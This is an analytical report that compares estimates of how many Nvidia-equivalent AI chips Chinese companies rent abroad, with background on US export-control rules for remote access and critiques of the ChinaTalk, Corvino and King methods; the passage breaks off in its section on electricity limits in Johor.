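# How much computing power Chinese AI companies rent outside China

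## How Chinese firms rent chips abroad, and how the chips are counted

Training and running large AI models takes many thousands of specialised chips, and the best ones come from the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of these chips to China. Because of this, Chinese AI companies buy weaker chips that the rules allow and chips from Chinese makers such as Huawei. Some also use smuggled chips, and many rent. Rented chips stay in a data centre, in Malaysia or Japan for example, and the Chinese company sends its work to them over a network. This is usually called remote access, and US export law left it almost entirely unrestricted until November 2026.

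Nobody has published an official count of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates between 600,000 and 1.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit that expresses a mix of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s. Much of that threefold range comes from secrecy. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say. People who disagree about the number are also often counting different things, which is easier to clear up.

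### What a Chinese tenant rents, and from whom

"Rented offshore compute" means AI chips outside mainland China that a non-Chinese company owns and a company with a Chinese parent uses under contract. The largest arrangements are dedicated clusters, groups of linked chips that the owner reserves for one customer, usually for years. The biggest single variable in ChinaTalk's estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves the American cloud company Oracle and TikTok's parent, ByteDance.

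A customer who does not need a whole site can lease a block of capacity from a neocloud, a smaller cloud company whose main business is renting out AI chips. These leases are long too. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026), Noah Tan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, expects much of the capacity that cloud companies are building in Southeast Asia to serve Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years. The total amount that neoclouds supply is unknown. ChinaTalk heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing neoclouds for access but could not learn how many neoclouds agreed, and it regards this as the least understood channel.

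Chinese firms can also rent chips on demand. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, sell chip time by the hour to anyone who opens an account. The customer reserves nothing and hands the machines back when the job ends. Outsiders can find a dedicated cluster through its building, tender or loan, but hourly rental is harder to trace because it leaves only an invoice. A hyperscaler can also dedicate a cluster to one tenant, as the Johor case suggests, so the supplier's size is a poor guide to the kind of deal.

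In December 2025 the Chinese technology company Tencent struck a deal that, by Tan's account, gives it access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider for $1.2 billion, or $80,000 a chip. In a deal of this kind, Nvidia designs the chips, a server maker mounts them in machines, and the cloud provider buys the machines and so owns the chips. If the provider has no building with power and cooling, it takes space from a data-centre landlord, which the trade calls co-location. The Chinese tenant gets the right to run its software on the machines until the contract ends, while the provider keeps ownership of the chips. US export rules applied at only one point in this chain, the sale of the hardware, and the buyer there was Japanese.

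Chinese start-ups rent chips abroad, as do larger companies. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, has used around 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the B200's family) through an Indonesian data centre, according to a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Tan cites. *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*, a Tom's Hardware article, summarises a Financial Times investigation in which operators in Singapore described rising Chinese demand since April 2025, when Washington stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy the export rules.

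### What falls outside the term

Smuggled chips are inside China, in Chinese possession, and were taken there in violation of US export law. ChinaTalk counts them separately from chips that Chinese firms use over a network, and other analysts should too, but one supplier can be involved in both. Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia. It is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). If the suspicion is right, an analyst who counts all the servers Megaspeed bought as rented capacity, and then adds a general estimate for smuggling, counts some machines twice.

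Chinese AI companies also rent chips inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report on financing documents for 32 servers in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. The servers were made by the American company Super Micro and belong to Lingmeixin, a Beijing firm that describes itself on its website as a drone distributor. Lingmeixin bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, using a loan of 200 million yuan (about $30 million) from a Beijing bank, secured by the servers and the rental contract. According to the documents, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is renting the servers for 432 million yuan, or about $2 million per server. Bloomberg estimated that this was about 350% above the going US rate. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business relationship with Lingmeixin.

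The roles are the same as in an offshore deal, with a lender added, but these chips are in China and belong to a Chinese company, so they are not counted in the offshore total. If firms in China really pay several times the American rate for a few dozen servers, that price would give them a reason to look abroad when they need thousands.

Chinese companies also have their own data centres abroad, but the chips inside count as rented if another company owns them. For example, a Chinese firm might own a data centre in Malaysia that houses a foreign cloud company's servers. Chips bought by the Chinese firm's own subsidiary are offshore but not rented, and US law treats them differently. Since November 2023, an exporter has needed a US licence to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company operates. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce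 Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, restated this rule in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

BIS had to repeat itself, which suggests that some sellers had read the rules differently. Quartz (2026) reported that the guidance related to whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had been able to acquire high-end processors. Bona fide data-centre operators who otherwise complied with the rules could keep using and servicing the chips they had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). So an unknown number of chips owned by Chinese subsidiaries may be running abroad, and a careless count could count them as rented.

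### Why renting was lawful before November 2026

Export controls developed to regulate goods that cross borders. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the purpose of the October 2022 measures as "restricting certain exports to China" that would help its military and its surveillance apparatus. An engineer in Beijing can use a chip in Johor remotely without the chip entering China.

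In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through a grid or a cloud fell outside the export regulations, and it reaffirmed the opinion in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It also explains that BIS saw no export in hosted software if the foreign user could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. On that reading, a data centre could sell a Chinese firm time on a chip that nobody could ship to the firm without a licence.

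The same held inside the United States. Selling chips to a company operating on American soil is not an export, even if the buyer has a foreign parent, so BIS had little control over American data centres with Chinese customers. It had more control over data centres abroad, because it could have attached conditions about end users to the chips' export licences. Tan notes that BIS had not historically done so, and suspects that Chinese companies have mostly preferred third countries anyway, since the US government can gather intelligence more easily inside the United States.

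The Biden administration tried to change this in its last days with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen close partners would have kept unrestricted access to advanced chips, and China would have stayed under an effective ban. Every other country, including Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, would have had a cap for 2025 to 2027 equal to roughly 50,000 H100s (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, *Silent Saboteurs*, 2025). Countries that aligned their own controls with Washington's could have received up to double that, and American cloud companies with government approval could have built outside the cap. The low end of ChinaTalk's range for Chinese remote access is twelve times the basic cap for one country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also covered renting directly. A provider was to treat it as a red flag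 if its computing services would help a company with a Chinese parent train certain advanced models.

The rule never bound anyone. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally rescind it until November 2026, when its regulation *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also required licences for large-scale renting for the first time.

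Congress had been working on the same gap through the Remote Access Security Act. The act would extend export control law to access "through a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service", as quoted by the law firm Baker McKenzie. This would apply only where the Commerce Secretary finds that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The act would give BIS the authority to write such rules but would not itself ban anything. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 and stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current one by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's page on the *Remote Access Security Act*, and the Senate sent it to its Banking Committee. A companion bill from Senator David McCormick went to the same committee in December 2025, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. Neither has become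 law. In mid-November 2026 the Associated Press still described the House vote as the bill's latest success.

The US government may not accept that every past rental was lawful. The preamble and text of the new regulation make claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects with Chinese remote users. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), calls these claims "significant but contestable". A lawful rental contract also did not legalise an unlawful shipment, such as one that brought chips to the data centre through a false declaration.

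### The two units, H100e and TPP

Offshore clusters contain several generations of chips, so analysts use H100e to account for differences in speed. They divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100, then multiply by the number of chips. ChinaTalk takes this method from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, and gives the B200 a value of about 2.5. Nvidia's published peak speeds give a value of about 2.3. With these two values, Tencent's 15,000 chips come to between 34,500 and 37,500 H100e, which is a small discrepancy compared with others in this subject.

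US regulators use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. This agrees with Goujon and colleagues, who equate the Diffusion Rule's country cap of 790 million TPP with about 50,000 H100s. Dividing a regulatory threshold by 15,800 therefore converts it to H100e. The licence rule of November 2026 applies above 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

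Both units measure only theoretical peak arithmetic speed. The table gives the conversions implied by ChinaTalk's figures for chips inside China, with the B200 for comparison.

| Chip | Number of chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 197,789 | 62,363 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,423 | 116,423 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,352 | 223,658 | 0.15 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 498,971 | 0.77 |
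| Nvidia B200 | | | about 2.5 |

The H100e unit is most misleading for the H20. Nvidia designed this chip for China after the US tightened its limits on chips' arithmetic speed in October 2023, and gave it slow arithmetic but unusually fast memory. When a trained model answers a user, the chip repeatedly reads the model's parameters from memory, and the speed of that reading often matters more than arithmetic speed. According to ChinaTalk, the H20 is arguably better than an H100 at this work. Ten thousand H20s count as 1,500 H100e, but they may be worth 10,000 or more for serving users.

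By contrast, the score overstates the H800's usefulness in big clusters. Nvidia slowed the chip's links to other chips to comply with the 2022 export rules, but the H800 still counts as a full 1.00. It is unclear whether Huawei's chips reach their advertised speeds.

This affects rented chips less than chips in China, because so many of the rented ones are recent, unmodified Nvidia products running Nvidia's own software. It becomes a problem when the two stocks are compared. Measured in H100e, Chinese firms have more computing power abroad than in their H20s at home, but they might not have more for answering users.

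### Contracted, installed and used capacity

Even when measured in the same unit, one deal can have three accurate figures for its capacity. Contracted capacity is what the parties have agreed to. Installed capacity is the chips running on a given date. Used capacity is the portion of those chips doing work for the customer.

Suppose a neocloud signs a contract to supply a Chinese firm with 10,000 B200s. Each B200 counts as 2.5 H100e, so the contract covers 25,000 H100e. A year later the power connection is late and only 4,000 chips are running, so 10,000 H100e are installed. The tenant keeps them busy 60% of the time, so they do the work of 6,000 H100e in constant use. A newspaper reporting the contract, an inspector counting installed chips and an engineer reading the usage logs would all give correct figures, but the highest would be about four times the lowest.

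Public evidence tends to give the first of these numbers, because companies announce deals and tender documents list what a buyer wants. Tencent's 15,000 chips are the number contracted, while INF Tech has reportedly been using the 2,300 chips available to it. ChinaTalk based part of its estimate of remote access on tender documents and press reports, with a narrower range for sites such as INF Tech's where reports confirm the number of chips. It then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered access, but did not subtract chips that have burned out. A companion article in the same newsletter instead works backwards from the computing that Chinese models need. That method starts from use, so it misses any chips that tenants have reserved but left idle.

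For on-demand rental, the first two numbers hardly exist, because the customer has no standing contract and the chips go to another customer an hour later. The sensible measure is chip-hours. A firm that buys 2,400 chip-hours a day is using the equivalent of 100 chips around the clock, even if it used 800 chips for three hours. Counting all 800 would overstate the firm's use eightfold, and leaving the firm out because it has no reserved cluster would miss its use entirely.

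## The estimate of about one million H100-equivalents

The most detailed public case for a high estimate is a supply-side study that ChinaTalk published in April 2026. Its author, Aqib Zakaria, tried to count every AI chip that China can use, wherever it is. His median estimate for the chips that Chinese companies use remotely is 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The range is wide because this part of the count is so uncertain; he calls it "the mother of all uncertainties".

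The figure is less surprising than it looks, though Zakaria expected it to shock some readers. Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy B200s could rent as many as a cloud provider would supply. Rented chips also tend to be new, and each new chip counts as more H100e. About 410,000 B200s equal 1,026,000 H100e, and about 90,000 would match the roughly 1.5 million H20s that Chinese firms bought. Zakaria also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the leading chip designers have supplied 20 million H100e in total, so the Chinese tenants' share would be about 5%.

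A few large sites can also add up quickly. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) puts one Oracle data centre in Indonesia at 84,000 H100e, and twelve of that size would nearly reach Zakaria's median. (Epoch does not name the tenant there.)

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also estimated that China has about 1 million H100e through remote access in 2026, and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to the Russian trade outlet ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). It is unclear whether the institute did its own count or relied on Zakaria's. The dates of the two estimates also differ, and if rented capacity is growing as fast as the institute forecasts, a million in October implies somewhat less than a million in April.

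### How the simulation works

Zakaria used the Monte Carlo method, in which the analyst gives each uncertain input a range and a computer tries many combinations. He set ranges for the dedicated clusters in Southeast Asia that serve Chinese companies, including the one in Johor and projects by Tencent and Alibaba, and for data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia. He also set a range for the multiplier for undiscovered deals.

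The computer picks a random value from each range, calculates a total, and repeats the process. Zakaria ran 200,000 rounds for his smuggling estimate, which uses the same method. The median is the middle result, and analysts usually report the range that contains the central 90% of results. Zakaria labels the ranges for his other estimates as 90% ranges, but he doesn't label the one for remote access.

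Here is a small example with invented ranges:

- One cluster is like INF Tech's, with 2,300 Blackwell chips, and holds 5,500 to 6,000 H100e.
- Another is like Tencent's deal in Japan for 15,000 B200s. All of them would make 37,500 H100e, but if some have yet to arrive, the cluster might hold only 20,000.
- The largest is a giant site that analysts know only from press reports, with 100,000 to 400,000 H100e.
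- The multiplier is between 1.2 and 2.0.

If every value within a range is equally likely, three rounds might look like this:

| Round | Small cluster | Medium cluster | Giant cluster | Sum | Multiplier | Result (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,700 | 30,000 | 250,000 | 285,700 | 1.5 | 428,550 |
| 2 | 5,800 | 22,000 | 130,000 | 157,800 | 1.3 | 205,140 |
| 3 | 5,600 | 36,000 | 370,000 | 411,600 | 1.8 | 740,880 |

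Over many rounds of the simulation, the median is about 445,000 H100e, and 90% of results fall between about 230,000 and 730,000. Combining all the low ends or all the high ends would give a wider range, from 150,000 to almost 890,000. The simulation's range is narrower because the inputs are rarely all low or all high in the same round.

If the giant site were known to have exactly 250,000 H100e, the 90% range would narrow to 350,000–560,000. Fixing the multiplier at 1.6 instead would narrow it much less, to 240,000–670,000. An exact count of the small cluster would not visibly change the range.

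### What drives the million

Zakaria released his code and a table of inputs with the article. The Southeast Asian projects contribute most to the total, and Johor is the biggest variable, so one good measurement there would improve the estimate more than finding many small deals. Epoch AI's work on Batam shows how an outsider might take such a measurement. Its researchers combined satellite images of the cooling equipment, company statements, and a video of the fans running. They estimated the site's capacity at 40,000 H100e from May 2025 and 84,000 from April 2026, when a third building began operating. This method measures the size of a site but doesn't identify its customer.

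The multiplier is harder to check, and the article does not give its value. If it applies to the whole sum, it also scales up any error in the Johor figure. An overstatement of 100,000 H100e there becomes 150,000 at a multiplier of 1.5. Scaling up the largest clusters would also be odd, because a site the size of Johor is hard to hide. Undiscovered capacity is more likely to consist of leases from neoclouds and hourly rentals, and a larger Johor figure is no reason to raise the estimate of those. In the example above, applying the multiplier only to the small and medium clusters lowers the median from about 445,000 to about 305,000. But Zakaria thinks that the unknown neocloud capacity could change his estimate a great deal, so a low multiplier could also be wrong.

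Analysts estimating the scale of smuggling can draw on detection rates for other crimes. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) assumes that journalists and prosecutors have detected between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, with a median of 25%, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). At a 25% detection rate, the total number of diverted chips is four times the number detected. Analysts have no similar comparison for lawful rental. Because it doesn't lead to indictments, there are also no court documents like those that reveal years of earlier shipments in smuggling cases.

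The cluster ranges can also share an error. If press reports generally describe contracted rather than installed chips, every range based on them is too high. Epoch's researchers handled a similar problem in their 2025 smuggling estimate by adding a common random shock to three of its parts, because separate draws would have made the combined range too narrow. Unless Zakaria's model links its cluster ranges similarly, its range for rented chips is probably too narrow.

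A single news report can change this kind of estimate substantially. When prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of plotting to sell about $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, Zakaria raised his median for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. A report on the Johor cluster could change the rented figure similarly. CNAS (2025), the Washington think tank whose smuggling model Zakaria built on, described its result as a "distribution of possible outcomes" rather than a sum of confirmed cases. The estimate of about one million rented H100e should be read the same way.

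### China's 2.8 million H100e by source

Zakaria added the rented chips to three other sources, all inside China. The shares below follow from his medians.

| Source | Median, H100e | Range, H100e | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Legal imports | about 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
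| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

Rented chips are the largest single source in this count. Zakaria writes that they surpass "all other sources", which is true only of each source separately. The other three total about 1.8 million, so the rented chips add about 56% to the stock in China. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, writes that ChinaTalk's million would add at least 80%, which implies a smaller stock in China of no more than about 1.3 million. King's own bounds are 670,000 and 9 million.

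The lead over Chinese-made chips is only 122,000 H100e, well within the error of either figure. Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C account for 78% of the Chinese-made total, and Zakaria attributes most of the uncertainty in that total to converting such chips into H100e. He is most confident about legal imports, because the sellers are public companies whose filings give an idea of their sales to China.

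The smuggled part of Zakaria's count is the most likely to be too low. For 2024, Zakaria took CNAS's median of 140,000 chips and counted each as one H100e. CNAS assumed that about a third were slower A100s, and Epoch converts the CNAS estimate to only 103,000 H100e. But Epoch's own median for 2024 and 2025 together is 660,000 H100e, because it assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. Using that median in Zakaria's count raises the total to about 3.05 million H100e and lowers the rented share to 34%.

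A later figure could change how rented and smuggled chips rank. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At the rate implied by Epoch's estimate for Batam, about 1,170 H100e per megawatt, 1.5 gigawatts would be 1.75 million H100e. The true equivalent is probably lower, because Batam has recent chips and older ones do less work per watt. It could still be around a million, which would put smuggled chips level with Zakaria's figure for rented ones. However, the SemiAnalysis figure is from December 2026, so it may include chips that arrived after his count.

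The Institute for Progress also estimates a larger total, which ServerNews reports as 4.6 million H100e in October 2026, covering the same four kinds of source. One million rented would be only about 22% of that. By the end of 2027, the institute expects a total of 8.8 million, of which 2.8 million, or 32%, would be rented. The two studies roughly agree on the rented amount but differ on how much China has at home.

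Megaspeed's chips could account for a lot of double counting. Epoch's researchers cite reporting that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. They treat the missing 50,000, or about 111,000 H100e, as possibly smuggled, so only the 86,000 could be rented capacity.

Zakaria's range for the total, 1.8 to 4.8 million, comes from adding the low ends of the four estimates and then the high ends. For the true total to lie near either end, all four estimates would have to be badly wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the 90% range is closer to 2.2 to 4.0 million. The total may therefore be somewhat less uncertain than the study's range suggests, but this doesn't narrow the range for rented chips.

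China's National Data Administration provides an official figure to compare with the other three rows. It put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second. The newspaper does not give the precision of those operations, and an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The official figure therefore equals 1.6 million H100e if the operations are 16-bit, which is not far below Zakaria's 1.8 million for chips inside China, but only 0.8 million if they are 8-bit. It presumably covers machines in China, so it can't be used to check the estimate of one million H100e rented abroad.

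### The estimate from demand

Nick Corvino's companion study in ChinaTalk, published the day after Zakaria's, works backwards from demand. Corvino also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, and neither author shared his number until both had finished.

He first estimated that China needs 237,000 H100e running continuously for inference, the work of running trained models for users. About 300 million casual users who send a few short queries a day need only around 1,000 H100e. Business customers who connect their own software to AI models are the largest category, at 50,000. Recommendation systems for shopping and video apps use another 30,000. Surveillance, military and industrial uses take 45,000, the figure he trusts least.

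The evidence for the estimate is indirect. For example, the business figure starts from OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 organisations each use more than 1 trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 use more than 10 billion, which makes at least 290 trillion in total. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. Corvino assumed that one H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour, so OpenAI's business customers would keep about 41,000 H100e running around the clock. He then added rough guesses for Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and others, and set Chinese demand at about 40% of the American total.

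Chips that serve users also sit idle at night and between requests. Corvino assumed that they run 55% of the time, so keeping 237,000 running on average would take about 431,000 installed chips.

For training, he started from the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. He raised this by half because he thinks Chinese laboratories understate how much computing they use. He then estimated the yearly needs of five major laboratories, ten mid-sized ones and five state or military-linked groups, and added video, image and self-driving models. The total was 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months of the year at 80% utilisation, each chip supplies 2,336 hours, so China needs about 128,000 H100e for training.

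Inference and training together require about 558,000 H100e. Corvino calls this a floor, the fewest chips that could do the work. He estimates that 20% of China's chips are working at a given moment, while the rest are in transit, in newly built clusters, in reserve, or idle between training runs. Dividing the floor by 20% gives a total of 2.8 million. The total would be 1.9 million if the share were 30%, and 5.6 million if it were 10%.

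This last step, dividing 558,000 by 20%, seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes idle chips, because Corvino divided by 55% and assumed that training clusters run for only four months a year. If 20% of the fleet is busy at any moment, he should divide only the number of busy chips by 20%, which is 237,000 for inference plus about 34,000 for training, averaged over the year. This gives about 1.4 million H100e, half his answer of 2.8 million. His answer holds only if the 20% means something else, such as the share of purchased chips that are installed and in service.

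Corvino hoped that a demand estimate might help to show how much Chinese companies rent. Subtracting Zakaria's 1.8 million chips inside China from Corvino's estimate of 2.8 million leaves 1.0 million, almost exactly Zakaria's figure for rented chips. But the low end of Corvino's range leaves less than 100,000, and the high end leaves 3.8 million. If demand were 1.4 million, China would have more chips at home than it needs and would not have to rent any. Corvino also defines his fleet as the chips China has "ever purchased", which would exclude rented chips. If his total covers only purchased chips, it should be compared with Zakaria's 1.8 million, and the two estimates differ by a million.

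Even so, Chinese companies could have idle chips at home and still have good reason to rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained*, written before the release of GPT-5, describes companies and local governments that rushed to buy chips without the skill or the customers to use them. Many of these chips ended up in scattered, low-quality data centres, while good computing power remained scarce. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports that shortages are holding back Chinese AI. That seems unlikely if 80% of the fleet is idle, unless most of the idle chips are poor or badly placed. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, reject the common view that China's data centres stand empty, and say that published estimates of their capacity differ by a factor of 15. If they are right, Corvino's 20% may be too low and his total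 too high. At 25%, his method gives 2.2 million.

The match between the two totals is therefore weak evidence for either one, and Corvino says both could be wrong in ways that cancel out. It is even weaker evidence for the estimate of about one million rented H100e. Suppose the true total is 2.84 million, the sum of Zakaria's medians. If smuggled chips came to about 880,000 H100e, well within his range for them, rented chips would come to only 600,000. If the three sources inside China were all at the low ends of their ranges, rented chips would come to 1.7 million.

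## The view that the evidence supports only a wide range

If the agreement between ChinaTalk's two totals proves little, an analyst can decline to pick a middle figure. Cassia King took roughly this position in May 2026. She estimated that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and about 9 million H100e, so her upper bound is more than thirteen times her lower one. Her main conclusion was that nobody knows how much computing power goes to renters who could not have bought the chips.

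A range has the advantage of separating reports of deals, which support the minimum, from chip sales, which limit the maximum. Zakaria's median of about one million also depends on his multiplier for undiscovered deals. Some conclusions need only the minimum. King notes that Washington allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, reportedly up to 75,000 chips per customer. There was no such cap on renting when she wrote. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so nine Chinese companies would have to buy their full allowance to match the minimum of 670,000 H100e.

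### The floor of 670,000

King's floor of 670,000 chips may include some that had not been installed by May 2026. She describes the floor as what China "is known to rent", and she drew on investigative journalism, press releases and earnings calls, which often give the number of chips in a contract. She also writes that China "is renting, or will be renting" a sizable amount in Malaysia, and she separates the capacity already there from what is due in the coming years. If a third of the 670,000 were still to come, the installed floor would be about 450,000.

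Reaching 670,000 would take eighteen deals the size of Tencent's in Japan, so a few much larger sites probably make up most of the lower bound. A delay at one of those sites would matter more than several small deals that journalists missed.

King also thinks the actual number is probably around 670,000, the same as the floor, if the reports are accurate. This is odd, because it would mean that secret deals, neocloud leases and hourly rentals add almost nothing, or that they happen to offset the chips that haven't arrived. Zakaria assumed that undiscovered deals add a meaningful amount, and his median is 1.53 times King's floor, yet his range starts at 600,000, below that floor. The two studies disagree less about the reported deals than about how much to add to them.

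### The ceiling of 9 million

For the upper bound, King started from every advanced AI chip that the main American designers sold and removed those that nobody could rent.

| Step | H100e left | Removed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips sold from 2022 to 2025 | 20 million | |
| Without buyers that offer no cloud service, and without sales to China | 16 million | 4 million |
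| Without the chips that US frontier laboratories use | 11 million | 5 million |
| Commercially available to rent | 9 million | 2 million |

The sales figures come from Epoch AI, and its other estimates can be used to check each step. The first subtraction looks sound. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* attributes just over 5% of the world's AI computing power to China, or about 1 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together own roughly a third, or about 6.7 million. Almost 4 million of that is chips Google designs for itself, so Meta, which doesn't rent chips out, can own at most 2.7 million. China and Meta therefore account for up to 3.7 million of the amount subtracted, and Elon Musk's xAI could account for most of the rest.

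The second is harder to check. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, by Epoch's estimate, and Anthropic probably more than 1 million. King subtracted 5 million, so about 2 million must come from other laboratories and from growth in early 2026. She included data centres that opened as late as May 2026, because operators need three to six months to test new chips before customers can use them. The main unknown is how many chips Google's laboratory, DeepMind, uses, and Epoch isn't sure that it uses even half of Google's. If King assumed half a million too many for DeepMind, the ceiling should be half a million higher.

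The last 2 million are in a group that Epoch AI labels "Other", for which it has no full breakdown. The group includes dozens of neoclouds, such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, which rent out nearly everything they own, and government-backed "sovereign AI" projects, which may rent out less. An analyst therefore has to guess how much of the group's computing power is for rent.

Chinese companies could rent all 9 million only if every other customer left, including American banks, European start-ups and universities. Google would probably also have to stop some of its own services, because King subtracts the frontier laboratories' chips but may still be counting some that Google uses for its other products. The 9 million is the amount for rent, so the amount Chinese companies actually rent must be far lower. King calls the figure outsized compared with what journalists have reported.

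It also stops at sales to the end of 2025, so the ceiling had risen by November 2026, perhaps by a lot.

The estimates may be easier to judge as shares of the ceiling, the world's rentable stock of 9 million H100e. King's floor is about 7% of that stock, Zakaria's median is 11%, and the top of his range, 1.8 million, is 20%. That top share seems high, though not impossible, given how much of Southeast Asia's new capacity developers have built with Chinese tenants in mind.

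### What the cloud companies disclose

Each large cloud company could use its customer accounts to work out what share of its computing power Chinese customers rent, but none of the four that ChinaTalk asked would give the figure. King knows of no provider that reports it to the US government.

Cloud companies' public accounts are more useful for finding out who owns chips than who rents them. Epoch AI uses these companies' capital spending, Nvidia's earnings commentary and analysts' estimates to work out which companies bought which chips. About half of Nvidia's revenue from its leading AI chips in 2023 to 2025 came from Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Including their other chips, these five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But this evidence doesn't show whether a chip that Microsoft owns is being used by a hospital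 in Ohio or a video app in Beijing.

Outsiders know more about tenants that publish data on their own computing use. OpenAI owns very little hardware, but it disclosed the total electric power of the data centres it uses, and Epoch AI converted that figure into a number of chips. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, all American-owned. A power figure from ByteDance would probably narrow the range for rented chips more than any amount of further modelling.

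American providers have courted Chinese customers. Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* (The Information) that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure were both offering Chinese companies Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. Neither finding includes a number of chips, and some of the eleven entities may have been turned away.

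ChinaTalk wants the government to revive a "know your customer" rule that the Biden administration proposed in January 2024, which would require cloud companies to verify who their foreign customers are. It also wants Nvidia to be required to report who uses the chips of neoclouds based outside the United States. The Nvidia requirement may be more useful for measuring how much Chinese companies rent, because a rule for American providers alone would miss the Southeast Asian neoclouds.

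### A ceiling from electricity

The electricity supply of data centres limits how many chips can run in a place. This gives a second ceiling that doesn't depend on sales figures or customer lists. The obvious place to apply it is Johor, the southern Malaysian state next to Singapore.

Published figures for Johor's data-centre capacity differ. Fortune (2025) put it at over 1,500 megawatts in 2024, up from 10 megawatts three years earlier, and cited a count of more than 40 data centres operating or under construction. But according to *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026), in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, the research firm Structure Research found that customers had contracted for less than 400 megawatts in Johor at the end of 2023, and for more than 2,300 since. Fortune's figure probably includes buildings that had yet to open, because the state could hardly have added that much working capacity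 in a year.

In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) counted sites across Malaysia one by one and found about 3,000 megawatts under development. That figure covers only the computers themselves, not cooling. They argue that nothing except AI would need so much capacity in one place.

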